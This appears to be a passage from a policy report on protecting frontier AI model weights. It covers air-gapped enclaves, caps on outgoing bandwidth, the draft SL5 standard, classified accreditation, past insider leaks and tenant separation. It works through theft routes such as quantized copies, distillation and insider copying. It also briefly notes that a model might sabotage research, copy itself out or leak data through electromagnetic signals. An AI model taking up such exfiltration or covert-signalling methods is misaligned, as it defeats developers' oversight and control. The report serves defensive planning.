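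Repairs would also need more people on site. Two people with the highest level of vetting must be present whenever anyone is working in the protected area, and they must escort everyone else, including the chip maker's technicians. Hardware in large clusters fails often, so a developer would need enough vetted staff to cover every shift.

### Checkpoints and the cap on outgoing data

Isolation hardly affects checkpoints, the snapshots that the program saves regularly during training. If storage inside the enclave accepts 100 gigabytes a second, it could save a 16-terabyte checkpoint in under three minutes. One hundred such checkpoints would occupy 1.6 petabytes.

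Keeping an off-site backup in case of fire or flood is difficult because the draft requires hardware that limits how fast data can leave the enclave. Anything too large for that limit has to travel on encrypted physical media. The draft does not yet set a number for the limit, which each developer would be expected to base on the size of its model and the threat it faces. At 1 megabit per second, sending one full checkpoint over the network would take four years, so the developer would have to send drives to a second protected site.

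The cap on outgoing bandwidth is among the strongest ideas in the draft because it slows theft even when nobody notices the intruder. At 1 megabit per second, a thief using the whole outgoing link would need 185 days to take the weights, and one limited to a tenth of it to avoid detection would need about five years. Engineers could still monitor the run from outside the enclave, since sending out 10,000 four-byte measurements every ten seconds uses about 3 percent of the link.

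But a thief might not need the full file. Rounding each weight to half a byte usually leaves a usable model and reduces the example file to 500 gigabytes, which takes 46 days to send at the same speed. A developer should base the cap on the smallest copy worth stealing.

A thief could also collect the model's answers and train another model to imitate them, a technique called distillation. One megabit per second carries about 2.7 billion tokens of text a day, so a bandwidth cap that protects the weights does little to prevent distillation. The draft calls for additional measures, such as monitoring traffic and looking for data hidden in innocent-looking messages.

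The rule on physical media moves some of the risk from the network to the people who handle the drives. A drive that fits in a pocket can hold the entire weight file. Encryption protects a lost or stolen drive only while the key is safe. The draft requires two people to approve operations on weights or keys.

### Reinforcement learning without the internet

After the first stage of training, developers use reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts tasks and the training program adjusts the weights to favor successful attempts. The tasks can include fixing software, looking up information and operating websites. Many of these tasks normally use the internet, for example to install a software package or read a page.

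OpenAI's *Securing our frontier model training environment*, published on October 23, 2026, describes a move to offline environments for training and evaluating frontier models. *OpenAI says it's cutting off internet access for frontier model training* (Campbell, 2026) links the decision to a series of incidents. OpenAI restated the policy in November in *Managing frontier AI risk*, which lists sandboxes (sealed test environments) as the company's main safeguard for models still in research.

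This is the best evidence so far that a leading developer can work without internet access at this stage. However, OpenAI's goal was to contain its own models rather than to keep spies out. Its engineers can presumably still reach the training systems over a network, which an air gap would also prevent.

To work offline, a developer has to build substitutes for internet resources, such as a local library of software packages, saved copies of websites and imitations of online services. All of these would have to come in through the staging area. They go out of date, and a model trained on saved pages may learn less about handling websites that change. Tasks that depend on another company's online service would have to use a simulated version or be dropped.

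The enclave rules would also separate the model from the code it writes while practicing. The model has to run inside the enclave because its weights are there, but the code is new and unsigned, so it would have to run outside. Every command the model gives would then use some of the capped link's capacity.

Suppose the model works on 100,000 tasks at once and writes 50 tokens a second in each, and a tenth of those tokens are commands and the rest reasoning. Even if the developer keeps the reasoning inside to save bandwidth, as the draft suggests, the commands need 16 megabits per second. At that speed, the example weights could leave in less than 12 days. The developer would have to accept a higher cap, run fewer tasks at once, or find a safe way to run unsigned code inside the enclave. The draft does not resolve this conflict, which may matter more as reinforcement learning takes up a larger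 share of training.

### Experiments run by AI agents

AI models now write much of the code at leading companies and carry out a growing share of the research. The draft mainly considers a developer that is close to fully automating AI research. Such a developer would earn more from using its best model internally than from selling access to it, so isolation would cost it less revenue.

The protected model would run in the enclave and propose experiments, which would run in confined environments on the wider isolated network. The draft suggests that the model could save bandwidth by sending out only a high-level plan, and less capable models outside the enclave would write the code. This arrangement would suit experiments on small models, which developers often use to test an idea before applying it to a large one.

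Experiments on the protected weights would be much slower. If an agent wanted to fine-tune the main model or examine its internal workings, its code would need testing and signing first. An agent can write a program in minutes, so reviewers would soon become the bottleneck. If agents proposed 1,000 experiments a day and 5 percent of them needed the weights, reviewers would have 50 programs to approve every day. The developer could use AI to help with the review, but an attacker might plant code designed to fool it.

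### What the one-site rule does to large runs

Each weight enclave must be in a single physical facility. A developer can have several enclaves at different sites, but it may not connect them directly by network. For the largest runs, this may be the most restrictive rule in the draft.

A training run must combine adjustments at every step, so the network is critical even within one campus. OpenAI's *Supercomputer networking to accelerate large scale AI training* (2026) describes a protocol that OpenAI developed with AMD, Broadcom, Intel, Microsoft and Nvidia to make the links between GPUs faster and more resilient. When one campus lacks the power for a run, a developer can connect several campuses with high-capacity fiber.

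Suppose two campuses train the example model together, with a step every ten seconds. If each campus sends the other two bytes per weight at every step, they need a link that carries 1.6 terabits per second in each direction. A single exchange would take 185 days if outgoing traffic were capped at 1 megabit per second.

A courier could carry the data instead. Moving 2 terabytes a day by road is equivalent to a link of about 185 megabits per second, so the volume is manageable. But each campus would complete 8,640 steps between daily deliveries. Some training methods let sites work separately for hundreds of steps before combining results, and 8,640 steps is about 17 times the interval of a method that combines them every 500. The two copies of the model might drift so far apart that combining them would waste much of the work.

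Reinforcement learning should tolerate delay better, because other campuses can practice tasks with a slightly outdated copy of the model. In one version, which the drafters call speculative, campuses would exchange their adjustments to the model once a day on physical media. Each campus would also need its own enclave with its own copy of the weights, which would give a thief more places to try to steal them.

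The rule could change, because its drafters are unsure whether anyone can secure a long-distance link against the most capable states, even with several encryption devices in a row, and have asked for evidence. They already allow links between sites in the rest of the isolated network if each link uses two encryption devices from different suppliers. If they also allowed such links between enclaves at high speed, the developer could again train across campuses but would lose the protection of the cap on those links.

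Until then, a developer that follows the draft has to fit its main run into one facility. The existing regions fit this rule poorly because they spread their machines over several data centers. A new region or private facility could put all its accelerators in one place if the site had enough power.

### The Pentagon's plan to train on classified data

In March 2026, MIT Technology Review reported that the Pentagon was discussing letting AI companies train military versions of their models on classified data. According to The Decoder's *Pentagon plans to let AI companies train models on classified data*, each company would train a copy of its model in an accredited data center. The Pentagon would keep ownership of the data, and company employees would see it only in rare cases and with the right clearance.

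Models in classified systems could previously take secret documents as input but could not be trained on them. Engadget's *Defense Department reportedly plans to train AI models on classified military data* suggests that a model trained on this material could give more accurate answers about situations that resemble past events unknown to the public. But the model might also repeat a secret to a user who is not cleared for it. Agencies would probably need separate copies of the model for groups of users with different access, and each copy would need its own protection.

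The plan built on earlier work with the same companies. *AI Giants Work Hand-in-Hand With the Pentagon, Contracts Reveal* (Biddle, 2026) describes contracts from July 2025 with Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI, each worth up to $200 million. The companies agreed to build prototypes for uses from logistics to warfighting, and the prototypes became the basis of the AI tools now on the Pentagon's classified networks.

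The Pentagon does not appear to have announced that any classified training has begun. An official had said the Pentagon would first test how well models performed after training on unclassified data, such as commercial satellite images. Most of the public news since then has been about access to finished models, such as the replacement of Anthropic's models. The Pentagon approved a version of ChatGPT for unclassified use at the end of August after months of security testing, according to *The US military gets its own ChatGPT today* (Tucker, 2026).

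The Pentagon has made only limited use even of finished models. In Scientific American's *How exactly does the Pentagon evict Claude?*, a former Pentagon official said that the military used Claude more like a chatbot than an independent agent, in tightly controlled parts of its classified systems. In September, an unnamed US official told Vincent that they could not build agents on GenAI.mil, the Pentagon's unclassified AI platform, or connect other software to its models. These accounts suggest that the Pentagon still has basic work to do before it can train models routinely.

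If the plan goes ahead, it will need far less computing than frontier training. For a given model, computing needs grow roughly in proportion to the number of training tokens. Suppose that a full run uses 30 trillion tokens and occupies 10,000 accelerators for 90 days, or 900,000 accelerator-days, and that the Pentagon then adapts the finished model with 10 billion tokens of classified text. The adaptation uses 1/3,000 as much data, so it would take about 300 accelerator-days, which 64 accelerators could complete in about five days.

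Adapting an existing model behind an air gap is also easier than training a new one there. The developer has already found a training method that works, so engineers need fewer experiments and can test the code beforehand on unclassified data. A failed attempt wastes days instead of months. The plan could show that an accredited data center can handle training with almost none of the developer's staff inside. It would reveal little about keeping thousands of accelerators running for months under the same rules, and the resulting models would be for government use.

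### RAND's design for running finished models

RAND's *Highly Secure Inference Data Centers* (August 4, 2026) covers inference, the use of a finished model to answer questions, which is easier to secure than training. RAND proposes purpose-built facilities that would protect trained models at SL5, and thinks they could be built today with proven technology. This is more optimistic than RAND's 2024 view of SL5, though it applies to a narrower task.

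The design divides the facility into strictly separate parts connected by data diodes, devices that physically allow data to travel in only one direction. The most important components would have only the features they need. Engineers would use mathematical proofs, known as formal methods, to check that those components and the rules for passing data between parts of the facility behave as specified.

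RAND accepts that these facilities would not suit most uses. They would have limited connectivity, fixed software and restricted physical access. It recommends them for national security, emergency response and pilot projects.

The design would not work for frontier training, mainly because it depends on fixed software. A facility that runs one finished model can keep the same small set of programs for months, which gives engineers time to prove the programs correct. A training team changes its code constantly, and each change could invalidate the proof. A developer could still train in a weight enclave and then move the finished weights on encrypted drives to a facility of RAND's design. That arrangement would serve government users who can accept its limits, but the mass market would need far more connectivity.

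### What stays protected once customers are using the model

The draft *SL5 Standard for AI Security* prohibits outside connections to the isolated network, so a developer that follows it would have to copy the weights to less isolated data centers before selling access to the model.

Connecting an enclave directly to customers would not avoid the problem. If each customer receives 50 tokens a second, a cap of 1 megabit per second is enough for about 625 customers at a time. A cap of 1 gigabit per second would serve 625,000, but a thief could then copy out the weights in 4.4 hours. Spreading customers over 1,000 enclaves with a low cap on each would be very expensive, but it would be safer because a thief would have to break into many of them to get the same speed.

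The main protection available outside the enclave is confidential computing, which keeps data encrypted in memory while a program uses it. In a paper on applying it to inference, Pattern Labs and Anthropic set out two goals, keeping the customer's data private and the weights secret. The hardware isolates the program's memory and provides cryptographic evidence of what software is running, so a developer can release the key that decrypts its weights only to a machine running approved software. Irregular, as Pattern Labs is now called, notes that RAND's 2024 study strongly recommends using confidential computing, where available, for models that need SL4 or SL5.

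Confidential computing makes theft harder for a hacker who has taken over the host computer or for a dishonest administrator, but it is weaker against someone who can handle the hardware. According to the SL5 draft, the memory protection on Nvidia's Blackwell chips still depends on the computer's main processor, and commercial products do not claim to resist physical attacks. An intelligence service with an agent inside an ordinary data center could attempt such an attack.

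A thief also needs only one copy. If a developer installed its model at 20 sites, each with an independent 2 percent chance of a successful theft in a given year, the chance of at least one theft that year would be about 33 percent. Very strong security at the training site would not lower that figure.

For a model that goes on sale soon after training, the enclave protects the final weights for only a few months. Its other benefits last longer. An isolated facility makes it harder for an attacker to plant a hidden flaw during training, and customers would inherit any such flaw. The developer can also keep early versions of the model inside, including those without the safeguards it adds before release.

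The training code and research results can stay in the enclave as well, since a server needs only the weights and the software to run them. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues advise developers to limit how many places hold a complete account of a valuable technique. They think protecting such techniques from the most capable states could itself require isolated facilities. The enclave would help, although researchers would still know much of this information from memory.

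A developer could protect its best model for longer by keeping it in the enclave for research and using it to train a smaller one for customers. A thief who broke into a commercial data center would then get only the weaker model. The developer would give up the revenue from selling its best model, and a rival that accepted the risk of theft could offer customers a better model.

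## Whether classified accreditation stops the attackers AI developers face

Accreditation at IL6 or Top Secret gives a facility much of what a developer would need against a state attacker, including isolation from the internet, a guarded building and vetted staff. But the rules were designed for ordinary government computing and contain little about the special equipment in an AI cluster. Publicly known breaches also suggest that isolation works well against hackers on the internet but much less well against people who already have access.

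### What the draft SL5 standard is for

The draft *SL5 Standard for AI Security*, which has no legal force, is the most detailed attempt to specify what a developer needs beyond classified accreditation. A nonprofit task force founded in March 2025 released version 0.1 in March 2026, and no later version appears to be public. Contributors include security chiefs from leading AI companies and a former head of cybersecurity at the National Security Agency (NSA), though the draft states that they do not necessarily endorse all of it.

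The draft assumes the strongest attacker on RAND's scale, with 1,000 experts and up to $1 billion for one operation, and access that a state has built up over decades. Such an attacker might steal research as well as the weights, sabotage a training run, or poison its data.

An accreditation test cannot come close to imitating an attack by 1,000 experts working for two years. Suppose an assessor sends five people to try to break into a region for four weeks, which is 20 person-weeks of work. The attackers would put in about 104,000 person-weeks, roughly 5,000 times as much. A region could pass the test easily and still have flaws that the larger team would find.

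The drafters want SL5 to be achievable by 2028 or 2029. They do not expect every developer to adopt it then, but they want a developer to be able to switch within six months of deciding to. That is possible only if the slow parts are already in place, so version 0.1 concentrates on buildings, chips and staff programs that take years to prepare.

Even that schedule may be too slow. The SL5 Task Force's *The Security Level 5 Taskforce* says that the best current practices at AI companies fall short of SL5, and that automated AI research will probably arrive before SL5 does unless someone speeds up the work. SL5 would then come late for the companies that need it most, those close to automating their research, which are the draft's main intended users.

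The full SL5 standard will start from IL6. The *SL5 Control Catalog*, an unfinished online tool, describes IL6 as four layered sets of rules, with the later set taking precedence where two conflict. SL5 would use a different selection of the existing controls and add new ones. The catalog also has optional sets of controls for developers who worry, for example, that their own AI might act against them or that the firm building the data center is untrustworthy.

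A cloud company that already runs a Secret region could reuse much of its equipment and paperwork by building on IL6. However, the drafters have not yet published a control-by-control comparison of IL6 and SL5, so nobody can say exactly how much work would remain.

### How the requirements compare

The table compares the main requirements of the draft with those for Secret and Top Secret regions.

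| Area | IL6 (Secret) | Top Secret/SCI | Draft SL5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Network | Private links to the Pentagon's Secret network, and none to the internet | Links only to networks of the same classification, except through controlled transfer points | No outside connections, and a hardware cap on data leaving the weight enclave |
| Building | Secure room approved for open storage, or a cleared commercial site | SCIF built to ICD 705 | The relevant parts of ICD 705, plus mantraps and shielded racks |
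| Hardware | Federally validated encryption, and startup checks where the equipment supports them | Mostly the same baseline, as judged by an intelligence agency's official | Accelerators that run only signed code, resist tampering and keep their memory closed to the host computer |
| People | US citizens, normally with at least a Secret clearance | US citizens cleared for Top Secret/SCI | Private vetting in five tiers, and two people present in protected areas |
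| Supply chain | General controls from NIST's catalog | The same catalog, plus agency reviews of critical suppliers | Inspection and testing of parts, varied suppliers, and screening of all outside data |

The draft goes furthest beyond existing practice in its rules for hardware. It would require accelerators to stay secure even if an attacker controlled the host computer, and to encrypt everything they send to other accelerators. No commercial chip yet meets all these requirements. Chip companies have to design such features in before manufacturing begins, so a developer that wants them by the end of 2028 has about two years left to persuade a supplier and receive the chips.

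The draft's network rules are also stricter in places than those for classified data. In an ordinary SCIF, cables that carry unencrypted classified data out of the protected area need hardened or alarmed conduits. The draft requires this protection for all traffic from a weight enclave, even if the traffic is encrypted. An attacker who could break the encryption would therefore still have to get into the conduit undetected to tap the cable.

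Classified regions have some advantages that private companies cannot easily get. Government users can get encryption devices that the NSA has certified to a higher standard than the commercial devices in the draft. They can also use the Trusted Foundry program, which supplies chips from vetted manufacturers and is open to private companies only when they are working for the government. The draft recommends both if a developer can get government cooperation.

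These differences favor the second option, a new accredited region for AI developers. Its builder could combine government encryption and clearances with the draft's rules for chips and outgoing data. An existing region would need expensive changes to match, and a private facility would lack most of the government's advantages.

### Whether a company can vet its own staff

The draft's most serious doubts are about personnel. It proposes five tiers of vetting, based on how close a person gets to the weights. Everyone would complete a private version of the SF-86, the long questionnaire for US security clearance applicants. People in the top two tiers would also sit for interviews, and investigators would speak to their references.

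The company would repeat the checks every 18 months for the lowest tier and every 13 months for the highest. People with more access would have to report foreign contacts and travel, and those in the top tier would accept restrictions on later jobs. These rules are strict for a private employer, but a company can only check records it can legally see, and a foreign intelligence service will try to give any agent it plants a clean public record.

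The draft leaves open whether private vetting can be enough for SL5. It suggests that companies may need classified contracts, arrangements for sharing information with the government, or new legal powers. Privacy laws in California and Illinois could also limit how closely a company monitors its staff, and the draft has no settled method for screening non-US citizens to the same standard.

Brass-Gershovich and colleagues similarly concluded that, at the highest levels, some measures to protect research ideas may be impossible without government help. The experts they consulted rated human spying as highly feasible for every class of attacker, including the weakest. *Eight Ways the President Can Secure U.S. AI Companies* (Feldman, Xiao and Dagher, 2026) argues that Washington should treat the security of frontier AI companies as a national responsibility and not leave it to private business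 decisions.

Government vetting would exclude a developer's non-citizen employees. The operator of a private facility could keep them but would know less about them. Neither approach removes the risk from insiders, so the number of people with access matters a great deal.

Suppose each person with access has a 1 in 10,000 chance of turning against the developer in a given year. The chance that at least one does so that year is about 0.3 percent if 30 people have access and about 26 percent if 3,000 do. Better vetting lowers each person's chance, but it would have to lower it about 100-fold to match the effect of cutting the list from 3,000 people to 30.

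### What ordinary standards miss in an AI cluster

Two studies from 2026 looked for gaps that appear when operators apply existing security standards to AI data centers. *Data Center Security Standards for AI*, from the think tank the Foundation for American Innovation (FAI), considers a single-owner facility that trains frontier models. It found that the most widely used standards work well for the systems they were written for but were not written with AI training in mind.

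Internal traffic is one of the main gaps. Security teams usually inspect data as it enters or leaves a network, or as it passes between sections. In a training cluster, most of the data moves among the accelerators, and its volume is too great to inspect this way. If 1,000 machines each exchange 3,200 gigabits per second and one inspection device can handle 400, the operator would need 8,000 devices. An intruder inside the cluster could therefore be hard to detect.

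Baseboard management controllers are another gap. These small, separate computers inside each server let administrators restart and repair it remotely, even when its main operating system is off. FAI warns that an attacker who takes over the management network could spread across the whole cluster, and recommends protecting the network as strictly as the most sensitive system in the building.

The study raises similar concerns about firmware, the built-in software that runs chips, network cards and switches. An AI cluster contains a lot of it, from few suppliers. If a supplier refuses to let a customer examine its firmware, the customer may have no other supplier to buy from. A shared facility could have more bargaining power if several developers bought their chips together.

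Existing standards also don't protect checkpoints well enough. A stolen checkpoint is a usable copy of the model, so a developer that guards the final weights but stores hundreds of checkpoints on an ordinary file system leaves many near-copies with weaker protection. FAI recommends treating checkpoint storage as a highly privileged system with its own access controls.

Responding to an attack is also harder, because stopping a cluster to investigate is expensive. In the earlier example, a $1 billion cluster might cost $21 million a month, so halting it for a day would waste about $700,000. Managers might hesitate to stop a run over a faint warning sign, which would help a patient attacker. FAI wants operators to have response plans for weight theft and sabotage before either happens.

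These findings probably apply in part to classified regions. FAI examined NIST's SP 800-53, the catalog from which IL6 takes its controls, not IL6 itself. The extra rules for classified facilities address at least one of the gaps by protecting against leaking electromagnetic signals. An air gap also makes it harder for an attacker to reach the management controllers or steal a checkpoint. The rules IL6 adds for classified data do not obviously solve the problem of watching traffic among accelerators.

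### NIST's draft and what it leaves out

NIST published its own draft in July 2026, partly because *America's AI Action Plan* called for new standards. *AI Data Center Security Analysis* (Guo and Tomlinson, 2026) divides an AI data center into areas for computing, storage, user access and management, then compares it with scientific supercomputers. NIST plans to build on its existing security guidance for supercomputers.

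Guo and Tomlinson agree with FAI about management controllers and count firmware tampering among the most significant threats to an AI data center. Malicious firmware can survive erasing the disks and reinstalling the operating system. In a shared facility, it could remain after the customer who installed it leaves, so the operator would have to check the firmware before giving the machine to another customer.

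According to the draft, some chips have manufacturing defects that make them produce wrong results without any error message, and hardware in very large clusters fails daily and sometimes hourly. A saboteur could exploit this, because a few corrupted calculations would look much like these routine faults.

Guo and Tomlinson also count AI agents as possible insiders because agents can act on their own with access to sensitive systems. The SL5 draft mentions AI models that might sabotage research or try to copy themselves to outside systems, though version 0.1 has no defenses specific to them. Clearance rules are written for human insiders, so they offer no way to vet an agent.

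NIST's draft covers only the computing environment. It leaves the site perimeter, the building, the control systems for power and cooling, the supply chain and the staff to a separate effort. It describes threats from suppliers and insiders, but a builder could not use it to plan a facility or a vetting program. Classified accreditation is strongest on the building and the staff, so it and the draft could complement each other.

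NIST's draft would not automatically apply to a Secret region, because NIST guidelines apply to national security systems only if the officials responsible for those systems approve. Private companies can follow the draft voluntarily. NIST took comments on it until September 25, 2026. According to the draft, there are still no established security standards specific to AI data centers, so even a willing government sponsor would have no finished official standard for accrediting such a data center.

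### Breaches of unclassified government clouds

In the best-documented recent breach of a cloud that the US government uses, hackers linked to China read unclassified email in 2023 from the mailboxes of more than 500 people, including the US commerce secretary and the US ambassador to China. The hackers had obtained a cryptographic key that Microsoft used to verify logins to consumer accounts. A flaw in Microsoft's systems let the key work for business and government accounts too.

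The Cyber Safety Review Board, a panel of government officials and private experts, investigated the breach and concluded in 2024 that it was preventable and that Microsoft's security culture was inadequate. Microsoft had kept an old key in service long after it should have been retired, and could not establish how the hackers got it. The State Department, a customer, discovered the breach before Microsoft did.

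An air gap would very probably have prevented this attack. The hackers logged in over the internet, which nobody can do in a classified region. Such a region also needs its own login system, so a key stolen from the commercial service should not work there. The air gap offers less reassurance about Microsoft as a supplier, because the company also runs classified regions and builds them to largely the same designs as its commercial ones.

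In 2025, ProPublica revealed that Microsoft used engineers in China to maintain Pentagon cloud systems. These systems were at IL4 and IL5, which hold only unclassified data. No theft through this arrangement has become public. An air gap would have cut the engineers' live connection, but a malicious command could still cross the gap if a US employee carried in commands that an engineer abroad had written.

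The draft SL5 standard also relies on escorts for outside technicians, and it has a weakness similar to that of Microsoft's digital escorts, because a chip maker's engineer may know far more about the machine than the escort does. A developer would need escorts who understand the equipment, and such people are scarce and expensive.

### Leaks from inside classified networks

The best-known losses from classified networks came from people who had permission to use them. In 2013 Edward Snowden, an NSA contractor working as a systems administrator, took Top Secret documents and gave many to journalists. The House intelligence committee later estimated that he took about 1.5 million documents. He held a clearance and worked on systems isolated from the internet, so an air gap did not stop him.

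After the leak, the NSA said it would require two people for some tasks that administrators had done alone. The SL5 draft applies the same idea to the weights and the keys that protect them. A spy service would then have to recruit or deceive two people instead of one, which is harder and more likely to be noticed.

Jack Teixeira, a Massachusetts Air National Guard technician with a Top Secret clearance, posted classified material in an online chat group in 2022 and 2023. The Air Force's inspector general found that some people in his unit saw suspicious behavior and did not fully report it. The air gap again did not stop the leak, because he carried the information out as notes and paper documents.

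Leaks like Teixeira's threaten research ideas much more than weights. A description of a new training method might fit on one printed page, but a 2-terabyte weight file would take more than 600 million pages, at about 3,000 characters per page and one character per byte.

A less famous case more closely resembles the theft of a model. In 2016 Joshua Schulte, a CIA programmer, took many of the agency's hacking tools from a classified internal network with no internet connection. WikiLeaks began publishing the material in 2017. An internal CIA review, part of which Senator Ron Wyden released in 2020, estimated the loss at between 180 gigabytes and 34 terabytes. The size of the example weight file is well within that range.

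An air gap cannot prevent this kind of theft, but other controls might. The CIA review blamed weak monitoring of users and poor records of activity on the server. Requiring two people to approve any copying to removable media would have made the theft harder, as would an alarm triggered when one employee copied an unusual amount. Accreditation rules call for logging and monitoring, but even this intelligence agency's network did not have enough of either.

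Outsiders have also crossed an air gap. In 2010 Deputy Defense Secretary William Lynn disclosed that a foreign intelligence agency had put malicious code on the US military's classified and unclassified networks in 2008. The code entered on a flash drive that someone plugged into a laptop at a base in the Middle East. Public accounts do not establish whether it sent any classified data out.

A training facility might have an advantage at that last step. To steal the weights, an intruder has to get code in across the air gap and terabytes of data back out. A military network has many users who move files in and out every day. A training site could have only a few staffed transfer points, and its operators could check every drive that leaves.

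### Incidents in 2026

In June 2026 a US official said that Mythos, an AI model made by Anthropic, had found vulnerabilities in classified government systems. Senator Mark Warner had made a stronger claim at a hearing on June 11, saying that the model had got into nearly all of the government's classified systems within hours. He cited the head of the NSA and US Cyber Command, according to Associated Press' *Anthropic’s Mythos model found vulnerabilities in classified US government systems* (2026). The NSA and Anthropic declined to comment.

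This was a government test, not an outside attack (Constantin, 2026, *Anthropic's Mythos found flaws in classified US systems during a government test*). Warner's account is secondhand, and finding a flaw is a smaller achievement than breaking in. It is also unclear whether the testers started the model inside the networks. If they did, the test doesn't show whether an attacker could have crossed the air gap.

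Even so, the test is the strongest public evidence that accreditation leaves many flaws in place. Officials had presumably authorized most of these systems, in some cases more than once. If the account is right, an attacker using a good AI model could move very quickly through a classified network once inside. Air gaps would then matter more, because the defenses behind them would be weaker than officials had assumed.

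Attackers will not need Anthropic's Mythos models to find and exploit flaws. More than 100 cybersecurity experts and company leaders wrote in a letter quoted by the Associated Press that the models are good at this but "not uniquely good" at it. Defenders can use the same tools to find flaws before attackers do and fix them. In an isolated region, they would first have to bring the tools and each fix across the air gap, and known flaws would remain until the fixes arrived.

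AI developers have another reason to take the result seriously, because the model stored inside the region could itself have these skills. If it misbehaved or an intruder took control of it, it would begin its attack behind the air gap. The cap on outgoing data would then be one of the few defenses that did not depend on flawless software.

Hackers also got into an unclassified system used by the CIA and the Office of the Director of National Intelligence in November. *CIA, ODNI unclassified intelligence system hacked* (DiMolfetta, 2026) cites one person who confirmed the breach and another who said it had not affected classified systems. That fits the 2023 email theft, in which attackers reached only connected systems. The evidence is thin, however, because investigators often discover the full extent of a breach months later.

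A week earlier, NSANet, the internal network that NSA employees use for classified information, went down. The agency blamed routine maintenance. Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, denied that a cyberattack caused this or several other failures that week. He said many institutions were repairing and upgrading old systems at the same time (Tucker and Toropin, 2026, *Classified communications network at the National Security Agency goes down*).

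An air gap does not prevent an outage like this, and may prolong one because engineers outside cannot log in to help. IL6 leaves reliability requirements to each customer's contract, so a developer renting in a Secret region would have to negotiate them. The developer would likely also face more interruptions for repairs as AI tools find flaws faster.

### Breaches that have not become public

This evidence comes from disclosed cases, which are probably not typical. Snowden, Teixeira and Schulte became known because the material they took appeared in public. A spy who copied the same files for a foreign government would have tried to keep the theft secret. The CIA noticed its own loss only when WikiLeaks announced it, and its review concluded that if a state had taken the data and kept quiet, "we might still be unaware of the loss."

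The record therefore probably understates theft by foreign intelligence services, the attackers that SL5 is meant to stop. It may also overstate the share of the problem that comes from insiders who leak to the public. The lack of a publicly confirmed break-in at an AWS or Microsoft classified region is weak evidence that none has occurred.

Governments also rarely announce that an attack on a classified network has failed, so outsiders can't calculate what share of attacks succeed. A few serious losses over nearly two decades could mean that the defenses are poor, or that they stopped thousands of other attempts.

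Public investigations may also become rarer. The Department of Homeland Security dismissed the members of the Cyber Safety Review Board in January 2025, while they were investigating Chinese intrusions at US telephone companies. Without a similar body, the public would depend on breached companies and agencies to describe the breaches honestly.

The government has better evidence. The JWCC contract allows NSA-certified teams to attack the providers' systems as a hostile state would, and Cyber Command and the NSA presumably have detailed results from the Mythos test. A developer deciding whether to put its weights in a classified region should ask for a briefing on what those testers found and how many of the flaws the operators have fixed. A company with a facility clearance and a suitable government project would have a better chance of getting one.

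## How rival developers could be kept apart in one facility

A shared training site would give the staff of several competing companies the kind of inside access that Snowden and Schulte abused. If three developers each brought 50 people, 150 people would work behind the same air gap, and a spy employed by any of the three would already be inside it.

Besides their weights, rivals would want to hide which chips arrive, when a run starts and how often it fails, because a competitor could learn a lot from these details. The operator is another risk, because its staff may maintain everyone's machines. How serious these risks are depends mainly on what the tenants (the customers using the site) have in common.

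### Three degrees of separation

With virtual separation, tenants share servers, and software keeps them apart. The most important program is the hypervisor, which divides one computer into several virtual machines that each behave like a separate computer. With dedicated hardware, each tenant has its own cluster of servers, but the clusters share a region and an operator. The strongest option gives each tenant a separate hall or building, with its own doors and network, on one guarded campus.

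The table shows what tenants would typically still share. An operator could separate more at extra cost.

| | Virtual | Dedicated clusters | Separate halls or buildings |
|---|---|---|---|
| Administrators | One team | Usually one team | Only guards and utility staff, if tenants run their own machines |
| Management network | Shared | Usually shared | Separate |
| Storage | Same disks, divided by software | Often one large system | Separate |
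| Firmware | Same chips running the same copy | Separate chips, one update system | Separate update systems, but often the same supplier |
| Encryption keys | Operator's key service, unless tenants keep their own | Same as virtual | Each tenant's own |
| Power and cooling | Shared | Shared | Shared supply to the campus, separate equipment in each hall |

Tenants share some power equipment in every design. An accelerator uses much more electricity when working than when idle, so anyone who can read the meters could probably tell when a rival's training run starts or stops. The draft *SL5 Standard for AI Security* leaves open how to isolate shared power, cooling and fire suppression, and whether a weight enclave needs its own rack, room or building.

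The draft warns that an advanced AI model might vary the electromagnetic signals from its hardware to send data out secretly. In a shared hall, a neighboring developer's equipment could be close enough to pick them up. The shielded racks that the draft requires for weight enclaves would help, since the specification requires them to weaken signals by 100 decibels, a factor of ten billion in power.

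### How classified clouds separate agencies

Software alone can keep agencies apart in a Secret region, but DISA's rules would not allow that for AI developers. According to Microsoft's *Department of Defense (DoD) Impact Level 6 (IL6)*, the region's processing, storage and management systems form a closed environment connected only to the Pentagon's Secret network. Agencies can accept shared management systems more easily than rival developers can, because they work for the same government and their staff hold similar clearances.

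AWS separates its customers with a design called Nitro. It moves networking, storage and security functions onto dedicated cards and a security chip, which leaves a very small hypervisor on the main processor. AWS says that nobody can log in to the underlying server or read a customer's memory. Maintenance staff can use only a limited set of logged commands, none of which gives access to customer data.

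AWS says the same protection covers machines with GPUs or its own Trainium chips, according to AWSInsider (2024). These include P5 machines, which use H100s and which AWS also offers in its Secret cloud. An AI developer renting there would presumably get the same protection against AWS staff.

A review by the security firm NCC Group offers some outside evidence for these claims. It covered the design of Nitro's administrative commands and how AWS develops and deploys them, and it describes a design in which a malicious compromise would have about the same impact as a small hardware failure. In a presentation, AWS (2026) dates the review to 2023 and says that its service terms now make the limits on operator access legally binding.

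A design review is weaker evidence than a long attack by skilled opponents. Tenants must also still trust people at AWS, though Nitro shifts that trust from the many administrators who run the servers to the smaller group who write and release the Nitro software. A spy in that group could affect every tenant at once.

Customers can rent a dedicated host, a physical server reserved for one customer. According to the AWS security blog, an AWS guide explains how the company uses virtualization, encryption and dedicated hardware to meet a Pentagon requirement for physical separation. That combination would probably not be enough for an AI developer in a Secret region, because DISA also expects separate building space there.

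### Why a large training run needs whole clusters

A large training run fills whole servers, so other tenants have little reason to share them through virtual machines. For example, a run on 10,000 accelerators fills 1,250 servers with eight accelerators each. Security settings can also rule out splitting a server. For one protected configuration, NVIDIA's *Supported Platforms* requires all the GPUs in a server to go to a single virtual machine.

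Virtual separation would still matter for smaller jobs, such as preparing data or testing code. The operator might also run storage and login services for several tenants on shared servers. A developer that secured its training cluster but stored its checkpoints on a shared system would depend on software to keep rivals from accessing them.

Large customers often rent "bare metal", meaning they control the whole server without a hypervisor. The cloud company Lambda offers bare-metal machines with a separate network processor that the operator controls and the tenant's software cannot reach. Bare metal removes the risk of a hypervisor flaw, but it also gives the tenant deeper access to the machine, which makes the firmware check between tenants more important.

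The network between servers then becomes the main boundary between clusters. In January 2026 Nvidia introduced BlueField Astra, which lets an operator control the training network through the same processor that controls a server's outside connections. Tenants cannot see or change the settings, even when they rent bare-metal servers. This protects developers from one another but puts control of both networks in one place, where a dishonest administrator could do more damage. Housing each developer in a separate hall, with no cables between halls, would avoid this problem.

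### How confidential computing protects a tenant

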